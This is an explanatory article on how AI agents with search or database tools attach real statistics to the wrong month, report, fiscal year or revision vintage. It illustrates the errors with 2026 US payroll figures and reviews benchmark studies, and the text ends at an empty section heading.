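# When AI agents retrieve real statistics but assign them to the wrong period, report or date

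## What the error is and which dates a statistic carries

Period misattribution occurs when an AI agent finds a real figure but states it for the wrong month, report or publication date. An agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search or a database. People use agents to look up figures, including official statistics, which are published on a schedule and often change after publication.

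Suppose that in mid-October 2026 someone asks an agent for US payroll growth and unemployment in September. The agent replies that payrolls rose by 162,000 and unemployment was 4.1 percent, and it cites the September jobs report from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the US agency for labour data, dated October 2. Both numbers are real, but they come from the August issue of the BLS report, *The Employment Situation* (2026), which the agency published on September 4. The September issue did come out on October 2, but it showed that payrolls rose by 29,000 and unemployment was 4.2 percent, as CBS News reported in *Employers across the U.S. added 29,000 jobs in September, short of forecasts* (2026).

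The error changes what a reader would conclude. Economists had forecast 90,000 new jobs for September, according to CBS News, so the true figure of 29,000 was a disappointment, while the agent's figure of 162,000 would have been a pleasant surprise. BLS also puts the smallest statistically significant monthly change in payrolls at about 122,000. August's gain of 162,000 is therefore significant, while September's 29,000 shows no clear change.

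An agent reaches such an answer in a short loop. The model writes a search query, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the results as text for the model to use. The model then picks a page to open, and the software fetches it and adds its text to the results. After one or more rounds, the model writes its answer. The tool trace is the log of these calls, including their inputs and outputs. A wrong month can enter at any point. The search may return only the August report, the model may open both reports and copy from the wrong one, or it may copy the right sentence but take the month from the user's question.

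### The parts of a published figure

A reader can't use the number 29,000 without knowing what it measures, which period it describes, which report it came from, when that report was published, and whether BLS has revised it since. By coincidence, 29,000 is also the size of the first revision to August, which BLS lowered from 162,000 to 133,000 in the September report.

The measure is what BLS counted. Payroll growth is the monthly change in the number of jobs on nonfarm payrolls, adjusted for regular seasonal swings. BLS estimates it from a survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. It differs from the level of payrolls, which the Government of Nova Scotia's *US Employment, August 2026* (2026) gave as 159.1 million for August. The unemployment rate comes from a separate survey of about 60,000 households, which also counts people in work. That count rose by 406,000 between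 August and September. An agent that reported 406,000 as September's payroll growth would have the right month but the wrong measure, which is a different mistake from assigning a statistic to the wrong period.

The reference period is the month, quarter or year that a figure describes, though the data may cover only part of it. According to the technical note in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) for October, the household survey generally asks about the calendar week that contains the 12th of the month, and the payroll survey about the pay period that includes the 12th. The 4.2 percent for September therefore describes roughly one week in the first half of that month.

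The release is the report in which a figure appeared, and the release date is the day the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published it. The release date nearly always falls after the reference period, by a lag that differs between reports. The BLS calendar for the week of October 2, 2026 lists August job openings on Tuesday and the September jobs report on Friday. September consumer prices are not due until October 14, so the CBS News article could pair September's jobs with August's inflation and be up to date on both.

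The lag can also vary between issues of the same report. The September 2025 issue of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025) came out on November 20, 2025, after a federal government shutdown. An agent that assumed a jobs report covers the month before its release would have labelled the September figures as October's.

A single page can carry both the period a statistic covers and its release date. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation News Release* (2026) for September has the database-style period label "2026 M09" in its title and the release date, October 2, in its web address as 10022026. Someone used to writing the day first would read that as February 10.

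The last part is the vintage, meaning the state of a data series as published on a given date. The first published value is called the first print. BLS revises each month's payroll estimate twice, in the next two reports, as employers send late answers and it recalculates the seasonal factors. Once a year it also realigns the whole series with nearly complete counts from unemployment insurance tax records. The successive estimates of payroll growth for autumn 2026 were as follows.

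| Report | Release date | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | September 4 | +162,000 | | |
| September 2026 | October 2 | +133,000 | +29,000 | |
| October 2026 | November 6 | +186,000 | +60,000 | +165,000 |
| November 2026 | December 4 (as scheduled) | no monthly revision due | +3,000 | +144,000 |

Each row is a vintage, and the first prints lie along the diagonal. The values in the last row come from IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*. In the September column, the gain doubled in November and had almost vanished by December, so there are three genuine BLS figures for September 2026. A complete answer has to include the vintage of the figure it uses. The unemployment rate is simpler because the October report left the first-published figures unchanged, at 4.1 percent for August and 4.2 percent for September.

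The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) warns readers that its figures may change. Its *Payroll employment rose 162,000 in August 2026* (2026) includes a note that figures for the two most recent months are preliminary, and its *Archived News Releases* page opens with a caution that later releases may have revised or corrected the data. The archive is therefore a good source for what BLS first reported for August, but not for its current estimate.

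Other dates often appear near a figure but don't describe the period it covers. One is the publication date of a news article. EconoTimes' *US payroll growth slows to 29,000 jobs in September from August* (2026) appeared on October 31, four weeks after the release it drew on and six days before BLS replaced the number. The same article gives new claims for unemployment benefit for the week ended October 24, so a reader sees three dates in two sentences, and only "September" belongs to the payroll figure. The collection date, the day a tool fetched or stored a copy of a page, is even less connected to the figure because it has no bearing on which month the page describes.

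### The forms the error takes

An agent can mismatch any of these parts with the rest. The statements in the middle column below are all false, though most use only real BLS values and real dates.

| Variant | Faulty statement | What BLS published |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier period's value | "Payrolls rose by 162,000 in September 2026." | 162,000 was the first print for August; September's was 29,000. |
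| Right value, wrong release | "Payrolls rose by 29,000 in September, according to the August report." | The 29,000 appeared in the September report. |
| Right release, wrong date | "The September report, published on September 4, showed a gain of 29,000." | The September report came out on October 2. |
| First print confused with revision | "On October 2, BLS put September's gain at 60,000." | On October 2 the figure was 29,000; the 60,000 dates from November 6. |
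| Fiscal confused with calendar period | "Payrolls grew by 79,000 a month in the fourth quarter of 2026." | 79,000 was the average for July to September, the third calendar quarter. |
| Two periods swapped | "Payrolls rose by 29,000 in August and by 162,000 in September." | The first prints were the other way round. |

The US government's fiscal year begins in October, so July to September 2026 is the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026 but the third quarter of the calendar year. Companies choose their own fiscal years, so "fourth quarter 2026" can cover different months in two companies' accounts.

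The agent's reply about September belongs in the first row, but nothing in the sentence looks wrong because the month, report and release date match one another. Only the two values come from elsewhere. If the agent had credited the 162,000 to a report of September 4, an alert reader might have wondered how BLS could publish September's total in the first week of September.

The earlier period can be further back than the previous month. The September 2025 report has the same month in its title, so an agent that matched on "September" without the year would return that report's payroll gain of 119,000 and unemployment rate of 4.4 percent. Sometimes no correct value exists. BLS collected no household data for October 2025 because of the shutdown, and its tables show a dash for that month's unemployment rate. An agent that filled the gap with September's 4.4 percent would make the same error,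 and a check that requires a correct number for comparison would not catch it.

A verb can also attach a figure to the wrong period. At 8:31 a.m. on October 2, one minute after the release, newsroomamerica.com posted *U.S. Payrolls Rise 29,000 in September as Unemployment Holds at 4.2%* (2026). Its September figures are correct, but "holds" implies that August's rate was also 4.2 percent, when it was 4.1. BLS had described the rate as changing little, which is a statement about statistical noise and doesn't mean the two months were equal. An IBTimes UK headline two months later has the same flaw. It says unemployment "holds at 4%", but the article gives October's rate as 4.1. Whether people or AI wrote these headlines, an agent that reads them can pick up a false figure for the earlier month without making a mistake of its own.

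### Invented figures and old ones

Period misattribution differs from the more familiar error of inventing a number. If the agent had answered that payrolls rose by 95,000 in September, the BLS reports from October to December would contain no such estimate for that month. The agent's 162,000 does appear in those reports, as the figure for August. A prior-period match is a value that equals the published figure for an earlier period and differs from the figure for the period named. It is good evidence that the agent read a real page but assigned the number to the wrong month.

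When a statistic barely changes, a correct value is weaker evidence that the agent used the right period. The unemployment rate stayed between 4.1 and 4.3 percent from March to October 2026, and it was the same in July and August. An agent that gave July's rate for August would have been right by luck, and the number alone would not have revealed the mistake. Payroll growth varies far more, so it is a better measure for catching this error.

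The other failing is a figure that is old but correctly dated. "BLS reported on September 4 that payrolls rose by 162,000 in August" remains an accurate account of that report even if BLS later revised the estimate. It is an unhelpful reply to a question about September, but the reader can see that it is about August and ask again. On October 1 it would have been close to the best answer available, because the September report was not due until the next morning, and the ideal reply would have said so. If the reply instead presents the August figure as September's, the month matches the one in the question, so the reader can't tell from the reply that the figure is for August.

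### Whether to call it a hallucination

Researchers use "hallucination" for fluent, confident false statements by a language model, and the term, read broadly, covers misdated statistics. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, adopts a definition of hallucination as "plausible yet nonfactual content". A payroll gain of 162,000 for September 2026 meets that definition because it is plausible but false. Cossio also has a category for errors about time, called temporal disorientation.

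His narrower terms also partly fit. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the material the model was given, and Cossio includes cases in which the model misreads a document or omits a crucial detail. An agent that reads "162,000 in August" and writes "162,000 in September" has made this kind of error. The newsroomamerica.com headline is harder to classify. If an agent relies on it and reports 4.2 percent for August, the answer matches the page but contradicts BLS. In Cossio's terms, the output is faithful, meaning that it adheres to its input, but fails on factuality, meaning correctness about the world. It would be wrong to call this the model's hallucination, because the error came from the headline.

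Cossio also reports a formal definition from the paper *Hallucination is Inevitable*. It compares a model *h* with a function *f* that gives the one correct output *f*(*s*) for every input *s*. The model hallucinates if, at every stage *i* of its training, *h*[*i*](*s*) ≠ *f*(*s*) for at least one input *s*. The definition covers any mismatch, whatever its cause, so a misdated statistic counts as much as an invented one. But it requires a single correct output, and "payroll growth in September 2026" has had three, so the definition applies only when the question specifies a vintage. The paper proves that every computable model must hallucinate in this sense by constructing a function *f* that disagrees with the model. This shows that any given model will get some question wrong, but not how often an agent will mistake August for September.

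The argument against calling this error a hallucination is that the agent took the number from a genuine document it had retrieved. "Hallucination" suggests that the model answered without relying on sources, and the usual remedy is to provide them. Cossio, too, recommends systems that retrieve documents before they answer, which this agent had already done. An engineer who reads the tool trace will want to know whether the September report ever reached the model. If it did not, the search is at fault. Otherwise, the model misread the page or mislabelled the number afterwards, and a better search engine would not help.

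"Retrieval fault" is too narrow a name for most cases, though. If a search returns only the August report and the agent copies the month along with the number, the answer is out of date but correctly labelled. The error occurs only when the month is also changed or left out, and unless the page already had that fault, the model introduced it.

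## Asking for the right period

Before an agent can look up a figure, it has to turn the user's words into a period and put that period into a search query or tool call. Someone who asks for "the latest unemployment rate" hasn't named a month, and "fiscal 2023" covers different months for different companies. If the agent picks the wrong months, the search engine or database can work correctly and still return a real figure for the wrong period.

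Suppose someone asks on October 13, 2026 for the latest US unemployment and inflation rates. The agent needs to know today's date and which reports BLS has published so far. The September jobs report is out, but the September consumer price report is still a day away, so the right months are September for unemployment and August for inflation. The agent must then express each month in a form the tool accepts. A web search might be "unemployment rate September 2026". A request to the BLS database needs a series code and a year, and the agent picks September from the months that come back.

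The latest available period at time *t* is the most recent period *p* for which *r*(*p*) ≤ *t*, where *r*(*p*) is the moment an agency first publishes a figure for *p*. An agent can apply this rule only if it has both *t* and the release times. It may need the time of day as well as the date. On October 2, for example, the latest month for payrolls changed from August to September at 8:30 in the morning.

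### Today's date and the reports already out

A language model has no clock, so it can use the current date only if the user or the surrounding software includes it in the text. Otherwise, the model may take the year from its training data, which end at a point called the knowledge cutoff, and search for the September 2025 jobs report when the user wants September 2026. The page it finds would match the query exactly, so the search results would give no sign of a mistake.

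A model that knows the current date may still misjudge which reports are out. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) measured how well a model could recall release dates from its training. They tested the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet without search or other tools. The error rates they found therefore describe an older kind of system, and Crane and colleagues already called the model "somewhat outdated now" in slides from June 2025.

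For each day in the 60 weeks starting on January 1, 2014, the researchers told the model to assume it was 5 p.m. on that day and asked for the most recent month for which an agency had released a given statistic. They asked ten times for each of 13 monthly series, including consumer prices, unemployment and retail sales. On 20.2 percent of days, more than half the answers for at least one series named a month whose figure the agency had not yet published.

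Consumer prices had such a problem more often than any other series, but still on fewer than 7 percent of days. Because the problems fell on different days for different series, the share of days with at least one problem was higher. If each of 13 series went wrong independently on just 1.7 percent of days, the share of days with at least one error would be 1 − 0.983¹³, or about 20 percent. Errors accumulate this way for an agent that writes a daily summary of many indicators, but not for one that answers a single question about unemployment.

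The errors clustered around release dates, as one would expect from a rough memory of the schedule. In early January 2015, for example, the model confidently answered that the December jobs report was out. BLS usually publishes that report on the first Friday of the month, which would have been January 2, but in 2015 it came out on January 9.

The opposite mistake was more common overall. In the days after a release, the model often still named the previous month, and some of its answers described this choice as "conservative". Crane and colleagues tried to correct this with a new prompt that told the model to name the newer month if it was at least 51 percent sure the report was out. In the two series they tested, accuracy improved for construction spending but fell for consumer prices, where more answers named unpublished months. They found no prompt that reduced the total error.

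The two mistakes have different consequences for an agent with a search tool. If it wrongly assumes September's report hasn't been published, it will look for August's figure, and its answer will be out of date but may be labeled with the right month. If it wrongly assumes the report has been published, it will search for a page that doesn't exist. The search engine may then return the August report as the closest match, leaving the agent with August's figure when it is writing about September.

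### What the model remembers about the figures

Crane and colleagues also asked the model for the values themselves and found that it mixed figures an economist would keep separate. It recalled quarterly unemployment and consumer price inflation well but missed many of the quarterly swings in gross domestic product (GDP) and industrial production. For the 2010s, its typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment and 1.07 points for GDP growth.

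Part of the GDP error came from mixing first-print and revised figures. The researchers asked the model for each quarter's fully revised growth rate, then found the weighted average of published values that best matched its answers for 1980 to 2019. The best match put a weight of 0.59 on the revised figure and 0.41 on the first print. When they asked for the first print instead, the weights were 0.66 on the first print and 0.34 on the revised figure. Asking for a particular vintage shifted the answers toward it, but the other vintage still had a large influence.

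They also tested whether figures from the following quarter affected the answers. Here the prompt asked for the first print of GDP growth in quarter *t* and told the model not to use data for any later quarter. The recall error is

ε*ₜ* = *yₜ* − *ŷₜ*,

where *yₜ* is the published value and *ŷₜ* is the model's estimate. The surprise in the next quarter is

ω*ₜ₊₁* = *yₜ₊₁* − *fₜ₊₁*,

where *fₜ₊₁* is the median prediction that professional forecasters made during quarter *t*. If the model used only what people could have known at the time, the two quantities should be unrelated.

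In a simple regression, the model's figures for the current quarter were unrelated to the next quarter's surprise, the gap between the actual result and what forecasters expected. When Crane and colleagues controlled for the forecast and for recent GDP growth, the coefficient on the surprise was −0.268 for 1960 to 1989 and −0.164 for 1990 to 2024 excluding 2020, both statistically significant. The negative sign means that the model tended to give a higher figure for the current quarter when the next one turned out better than forecasters expected. But the same regression over the whole period from 1960 to 2024 found no clear relationship. Crane and colleagues call the result "preliminary evidence", which seems right given how much it depends on the controls and the sample.

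An agent with tools doesn't have to rely on this kind of memory, but it may not use the tools for every part of an answer. In the same study, the model gave values for quarters as late as 2027, although its knowledge cutoff was April 2024, because it switched to forecasting when it had no data to recall. A model can therefore give a number for a period that has no published figure.

### Fiscal years and database labels

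An agent looking up company accounts may choose the right months but ask for them under the wrong name. A fiscal year may be named after the calendar year in which it ends or the one in which it begins. The twelve months from April 2022 to March 2023 are fiscal 2023 under the first convention and fiscal 2022 under the second. The fiscal quarters also differ from the calendar ones. This problem does not arise for a company whose fiscal year ends in December, because its fiscal and calendar periods are the same.

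In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) measured how often such labels mislead agents. Their benchmark has 500 questions, each about one number for a listed company, such as its revenue in a particular quarter. The correct answers come from Daloopa, a data firm that employs both authors and extracts figures from company filings, earnings releases and investor presentations. A language model wrote each question from a screenshot of the source document, which showed whether a value covered, for example, three months or a full year. About 59 percent of the questions concern a quarter, 33 percent a year and 8 percent a half-year.

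Kim and Huang tested four models in 14 configurations. All 14 had web search, and eight also had access to Daloopa's database through three tools. One tool finds the company, another lists its available metrics, and the third fetches values for the metrics and periods that the agent names. They also compared each model's ordinary mode with an extended reasoning mode, in which it does more intermediate work before it answers. They scored the answers with another language model, and the results were as follows.

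| Model | Database, with reasoning | Database | Web search only, with reasoning | Web search only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.8% | 88.0% | 19.8% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.6% | 86.6% | 69.2% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.2% | 80.2% | 70.8% | 51.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.0% | 81.8% | not tested | not tested |

The database made far more difference than the choice of model. Claude Opus did especially badly without it, partly because its search tool returned only short extracts and partly because it often declined to commit to an answer. Those failures mostly involved missing figures, so the errors that remained with the database are more useful for studying mistakes about periods.

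Kim and Huang saved the tool traces, so they could follow each wrong answer back to the period the agent had requested. The best configuration, Claude Opus with the database and reasoning, made 46 errors. Period confusion caused 29 of them, or 63 percent. Nine came from choosing the wrong metric, one from a wrong sign, and seven from other causes. Across all eight configurations with the database, period confusion caused 213 of 501 agent errors, or 43 percent.

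The best configuration confused periods about as often as the average, in 29 of its 500 answers (5.8 percent) against 213 of the 4,000 answers from all eight configurations (5.3 percent). These cases were a larger share of its errors mainly because it made fewer errors of other kinds, in 3.4 percent of answers against 7.2 percent. This fits Kim and Huang's explanation that the agents lacked information about the database's labels, which a more capable model can't supply by reasoning harder. The comparison is rough, though, because the researchers examined the best configuration's 46 errors in more detail than the rest.

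One of their cases shows the labelling problem. The agent had to find a company's revenue for the fiscal year ended March 2023. It requested "2023FY", a natural choice for a year that ends in 2023. But Daloopa names these years by their starting year, so the period from April 2022 to March 2023 is "2022FY" in its database. The agent had interpreted the question correctly, but it retrieved a real revenue figure for the wrong year and received no error message.

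The second case concerns guidance, a company's own forecast of its results. On March 11, 2021, the software company Domo announced its results along with a revenue forecast for the first quarter of fiscal 2022. The agent had to find the low end of that forecast, which was $56.5 million. It requested "2022Q1", the quarter being forecast, and got $60 million, a figure from a later Domo announcement. Daloopa files guidance under the period in which the company announced it, so the correct request was "2020FY".

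That label combines two conventions. Domo's fiscal 2022 began on February 1, so the results it announced in March were for its fiscal 2021, which Daloopa labels 2020. An agent that knew how Daloopa files guidance but not how it numbers years would have asked for "2021FY", which is also the wrong label.

Marriott Vacations sold $656 million of timeshare contracts in fiscal 2020, but Daloopa stores that full-year total under "2020Q4", so a request for "2020FY" misses it. Converting a fiscal quarter to a calendar quarter can also lose precision. Smith & Wesson's fiscal year ends in April, so its fourth quarter runs from February to April. Kim and Huang's table matches that quarter to the closest calendar quarter, January to March, but the periods overlap by only two months.

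Searching for the wrong period can also keep an agent from finding the right metric. The researchers took 58 questions on which the agent's first search had missed the metric it needed and repeated each search without the period filter. This found the metric in 26 cases. About half of those failures came from a mismatch in fiscal labels, and most of the rest came from the difference between annual and quarterly storage or from the way Daloopa files guidance. An agent that gets an empty result can see that it needs to try again, and Claude Opus still answered 76.6 percent of questions correctly when its first search failed. The agent has no such warning when the label it searches for exists but belongs to another year.

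### Results by fiscal year-end

If labels are the cause, agents should do best on companies whose fiscal year matches the calendar year. Kim and Huang found this pattern when they grouped the questions by the month the company's fiscal year ends.

| Fiscal year-end | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| December, non-US companies | no figure published | 95.8% |
| December, US companies | no figure published | 95.6% |
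| September | 42 | 78.6% |
| March | 17 | 64.7% |
| Unknown, US companies | 14 | 92.9% |
| Unknown, non-US companies | 27 | 77.8% |

The March result is based on 17 answers, 11 of them correct. With so few answers, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 41 to 83 percent, so the true accuracy could be close to September's or far below it. The gap between December and either March or September is more convincing than the exact March figure.

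The breakdown also accounts for an apparent difference between countries. Claude Opus answered 93.4 percent of questions about US companies correctly and 87.8 percent of those about other companies. But 48 percent of the non-US questions involved an unusual or unknown year-end, compared with 24 percent of the US ones. The difference disappears among companies with December year-ends.

These results come from one vendor's database, which supplied both the questions and the tools. If another provider labeled fiscal years by the year in which they end, the same agent could do well without any change. The authors' employer, Daloopa, sells database access, which matters when interpreting the large advantage of that access over web search. It is less of a concern for the finding on period confusion, because the authors trace most of the best agent's errors to undocumented conventions in their own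 product.

Kim and Huang write that better tool documentation "could address nearly two-thirds of current errors", but they didn't test this. The estimate assumes that an agent would read the added explanation, apply it correctly to each company and make no new mistakes on questions it already gets right. To test it, someone would have to change only the tool descriptions and rerun all 500 questions.

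### Default periods

When a question doesn't specify a period, the agent may use a default chosen by its developer. For *Bypassing Document Ingestion*, Mansouri, Pilla and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that connects GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to financial data from the London Stock Exchange Group. Most of the prototype's tools take a company name and a period. If a question has no indication of time, the researchers instruct the model in its prompt to "always assume it to refer to FY2023".

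The default made sense because the researchers tested the prototype on an existing set of questions written to go with particular company reports. A question could leave out the year because the report would show it, and most of the reports were for fiscal 2023. A live database has no such report, so the model needed another way to get the year. Mansouri and colleagues point out that questions for this kind of system should specify the period. They report 69.7 percent accuracy on the 990 questions about financial analysis, but they don't give a separate figure for the questions where the model had to use the default.

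Outside that test, a user who asks in October 2026 for a company's revenue probably wants the most recent year, but an agent following the same instruction would return a figure about three years old. The user can see the problem if the answer includes "in fiscal 2023", but will probably take the figure as current if it is given without a year.

Public databases also have defaults, though they often cover a range of dates. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, a basic request for a series returns three years of data. An agent that asks for unemployment this way gets a long list of monthly figures and still has to choose one. The setting "latest=true" returns only the newest value, and MCPBundles' *bls get series c4b*, a description of a BLS tool for AI agents, recommends it for this.

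The setting works well for a question about the latest figure. It is risky when the user names a month, because the newest value in the database may be for an earlier month. On October 1, 2026, a request for the latest payroll figure would have returned the August figure. An agent answering a question about September would have to check that the month in the response matched the month in the question before using the number.

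### What the date fields mean

A database's response usually includes enough information for an agent to identify the period if it reads the fields correctly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' guide to its data interface, *BLS Public Data API Signatures (Version 2.0)*, shows each value with a year, a period code and a period name. November 2013, for example, has the year "2013", the code "M11" and the name "November". The code "A01" marks an annual figure, so an agent that looked only at the digits could mistake it for January.

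A value may also have a footnote marking it as preliminary, but the sample responses contain no release date or vintage. An agent can tell from them which month a value describes, but it has to look elsewhere to find which report first published it. If it fills in the report's name or date from memory, it may attribute the right figure to the wrong release.

FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, represents a whole year, quarter or month by its first day, as its *What is the Date Format?* explains. The annual figure for 2004 has the date 2004-01-01. By the same rule, September 2026 is 2026-09-01 and the third quarter of 2026 is 2026-07-01. Someone who doesn't know this could mistake 2026-09-01 for a release date, or treat the third-quarter figure as July's.

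FRED also has a separate pair of dates for vintages, "realtime_start" and "realtime_end", which FRED's *Real-Time Periods* defines as the limits of when information was known. Both default to today, so an ordinary request returns the current estimates. To see earlier estimates, a user sets both to a past date.

Confusing the two kinds of date can cause the same payroll error. An agent that wants the figure for September 2026 might set the real-time period to September 1 through September 30. It would then receive the data available during September, when the newest payroll gain was August's 162,000, which BLS published on September 4. To get the first published figure for September, the agent should request the observation dated 2026-09-01 and set the real-time period to October 2, when BLS released it.

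The main fields differ as follows.

| Interface | Field | What it describes | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS | year and period | The year and month, or other period, of the value | Reading "A01" as January |
| BLS | latest | Whether the value is the newest in the series | Assuming that it is for the month in the question |
| FRED | observation date | The first day of the reference period | Taking it for the release date |
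| FRED | realtime_start, realtime_end | When the information was known | Taking them for the reference period |

The company-facts interface of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) attaches the fields "fy" (fiscal year) and "fp" (fiscal period) to reported figures. An annual report usually shows earlier years beside the current one. If these fields describe the filing as a whole, revenue for 2022 and 2023 can both be labeled 2023 because both appear in the 2023 report. It is safer to select a figure by the start and end dates of its period, and to use "fy" as the figure's year only after checking that it matches those dates.

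### Making the request explicit

The simplest remedy is to have the software give the model the current date, time and time zone with every question, so the model never has to guess the year from its training data.

The agent also needs a release calendar. FRED publishes one with the dates and times of announcements from the US government and other sources. The FRED Blog's *Mark your FRED data release calendar* (2023) explains how to search it for past weeks and months. Software can look up the last release before the current time and pass its reference period to the model. The model then doesn't have to rely on the recall that Crane and colleagues tested, although they didn't measure how much a calendar would help.

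The calendar has to be current, because a rule such as "the jobs report comes out on the first Friday" would have failed in January 2015 and again after the government shutdown of autumn 2025. Published figures can also take time to reach a particular database. fredr's *Get release dates for all releases of economic data*, the documentation for a package that retrieves FRED data, warns that the listed dates come from the original sources and may not match when FRED has the figures. If the calendar shows that a report is out but the database still ends with the previous month, the agent should check the agency's own site or tell the user that the new figure isn't available yet.

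Non-official statistics don't follow the release calendars adopted for official ones, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Data Releases with FRED*. So for a private survey, the agent may have to find the publisher's latest report and read its date.

For company accounts, requests with explicit start and end dates avoid most label problems. "April 1, 2022 to March 31, 2023" means the same twelve months under either naming convention, while "2023FY" does not. The tool can convert the dates to its own label and return them with the value, so the agent can check them against the question. Daloopa appears to have much of the information needed for this, since the published *FinRetrieval* data list each question's period in both fiscal and calendar form.

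Some interfaces don't accept full dates. BLS requests, for example, take only a start year and an end year, so the software has to select the month from the response. Vintages need a separate setting from the reference period. GDELT Cloud's *List FRED observations*, the documentation for a commercial data service, describes an "as_of" option that selects the vintage known on or before a given day. That name is less ambiguous than "date".

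If a provider keeps labels such as "2022FY", its tool description should state how it names years, where it stores year-end totals and whether it files forecasts by announcement date or target date. Kim and Huang suggest either adding these conventions to the documentation, along with each company's fiscal year-end, or changing the interface to accept both kinds of label. The second option leaves less for the model to work out, but the interface needs an unambiguous way to distinguish the labels, because "2023FY" is valid under both conventions and refers to different months in each.

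When the user's words are ambiguous, the agent can ask which months they mean or state its interpretation in the answer. "Revenue in fiscal 2023 (April 2022 to March 2023)" is only a few words longer than "revenue in 2023", and it lets a user who wanted the calendar year see that the figure covers a different period.

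## Finding the right edition of a report

An agent can search for "US payroll growth September 2026" and still get the August report as its top result. Each issue of a regular report covers the same subjects as the last in nearly the same words, so ranking pages by how well their text matches the query does little to separate one issue from another.

The jobs report is typical. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Summary* (2025) for July 2025 opens by reporting that payroll employment "changed little in July (+73,000)" and that the unemployment rate, at 4.2 percent, "also changed little". Fourteen months later, BLS again reported that the rate had changed little, at 4.2 percent. A search for those words without a date could return either report.

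Adding a date to the query doesn't reliably find the right edition, because a report usually mentions more than one month. The July 2025 report has its release date, August 1, 2025, in its header, so it matches every word of the query "unemployment August 2025". The August 2026 report, released on September 4, can likewise match a search for September 2026.

### How search systems score similar pages

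Keyword search looks for the query's words in each passage and gives more weight to rare words. BM25, a widely used method, also limits how much a repeated word adds to a passage's score and adjusts for passage length. A simple version of a word's weight is ln(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of passages in the index and *n* is the number that contain the word.

Suppose an index holds 120 monthly jobs reports covering ten years. "Payroll" appears in every report, so its weight is ln(120/120), or 0. If "2026" appears in 12 reports, its weight is ln(10), about 2.3. "September" appears in about 40 reports, so its weight is ln(3), about 1.1. Those 40 include the September reports, the August reports, which usually come out in September, and the October and November reports, which revise September's figure. Keyword search is therefore better at finding the right year than the right month.

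Many systems use embeddings instead of keywords, or alongside them. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, and training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The usual measure of how close two embeddings are is their cosine similarity,

cos(**a**, **b**) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + … + *aₙbₙ*) / (|**a**| |**b**|),

where |**a**| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in **a**. The value is 1 when the two lists are in the same proportions, and it falls as they diverge.

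Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, none with a simple meaning. The embeddings in the invented example below have three. The first measures how much the text concerns payrolls, the second measures how much it concerns unemployment, and the third is 1 for September or −1 for any other month. A user asks in mid-November 2026 about payroll growth in September, and the query's embedding is (4, 2, 1).

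| Passage from | Embedding | Cosine similarity | With 0.1 added for the right month | With a bonus for newer reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August report | (4, 2, −1) | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| September report | (3, 4, 1) | 0.899 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| October report | (3, 3, −1) | 0.851 | 0.851 | 1.051 |

The August passage ranks first on similarity alone because its balance of payrolls and unemployment matches the query's, which outweighs the wrong month. Adding 0.1 for the right month puts September first, as would filtering out the other months. The last column adds 0.2 for the newest report and 0.1 for the one before it, which puts October first.

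Actual embeddings have the same weakness. Han, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Meets Temporal Graphs*, point out that two sentences about a company's revenue tend to get highly similar embeddings when they differ only in the year and the amount. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents to use in its answer.)

Chen, Chen and Chen (2026) prove a related limit in *DeFuzzRAG*. A rule that uses only the cosine similarity between two dates can't tell which is earlier, because swapping the dates doesn't change their similarity. This matters for requests such as "before September" or "the latest report". Software can avoid the problem by comparing the dates as dates. The proof doesn't explain why search misses a month that the user names, because finding a named month requires only a match.

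### How often search finds the right year

*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested search on company filings, where each annual report resembles the one before. The benchmark uses 2,472 SEC filings from 2020 to 2025, covering 43 companies and split into 15,311 passages averaging 2,649 words. Its 7,500 questions are divided equally among details within one passage, comparisons between companies, and changes at one company over several years. A language model drafted the questions, two models checked them, and people reviewed the ones that passed.

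On the questions about changes over time, keyword search found evidence from the right year in 94.3 percent of cases, compared with 74.7 percent for an embedding model adapted to finance. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the weight keyword search gives to distinctive terms such as years. The embedding model represents the general meaning of a passage and loses some detail about time. Representing general meaning helped when companies described similar things in different words. On comparison questions, the embedding model found evidence for more than one company in 23.8 percent of cases, compared with 10.4 percent for keyword search.

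Finding the right passage is harder than finding the right year. On the year-tracking questions, keyword search ranked a passage needed for the answer first 29.8 percent of the time, and the finance model did so 8.1 percent of the time. Jiang and colleagues also tried a re-ranker, a model that scores each search result against the query and reorders them. It raised the finance model's rate to 18.2 percent but lowered keyword search's rate to 26.9 percent.

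An equal mix of the two kinds of search put a needed passage first only 16.0 percent of the time. On average, only 6 percent of the distinct passages in the two methods' top results appeared in both lists.

Better search scores didn't always lead to better answers. On a sample of 500 year-tracking questions, GPT-5 answered 18.8 percent correctly with the combined search and re-ranking but only 12.4 percent with keyword search and re-ranking, although the keyword results contained slightly more of the needed passages. When the researchers supplied the right passages, GPT-5 answered 43.5 percent of the full set correctly. The gap is large, but it is only a rough measure of how much accuracy was lost to imperfect search, because the samples differ.

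The study used two embedding models, a finance model and a general one that the researchers picked because it was the most downloaded. Both were small by current standards, and a larger model might separate the years better. The 94.3 percent for keyword search is also for telling years apart, and for the reason given above it may not carry over to monthly reports.

### Passages that have lost their date

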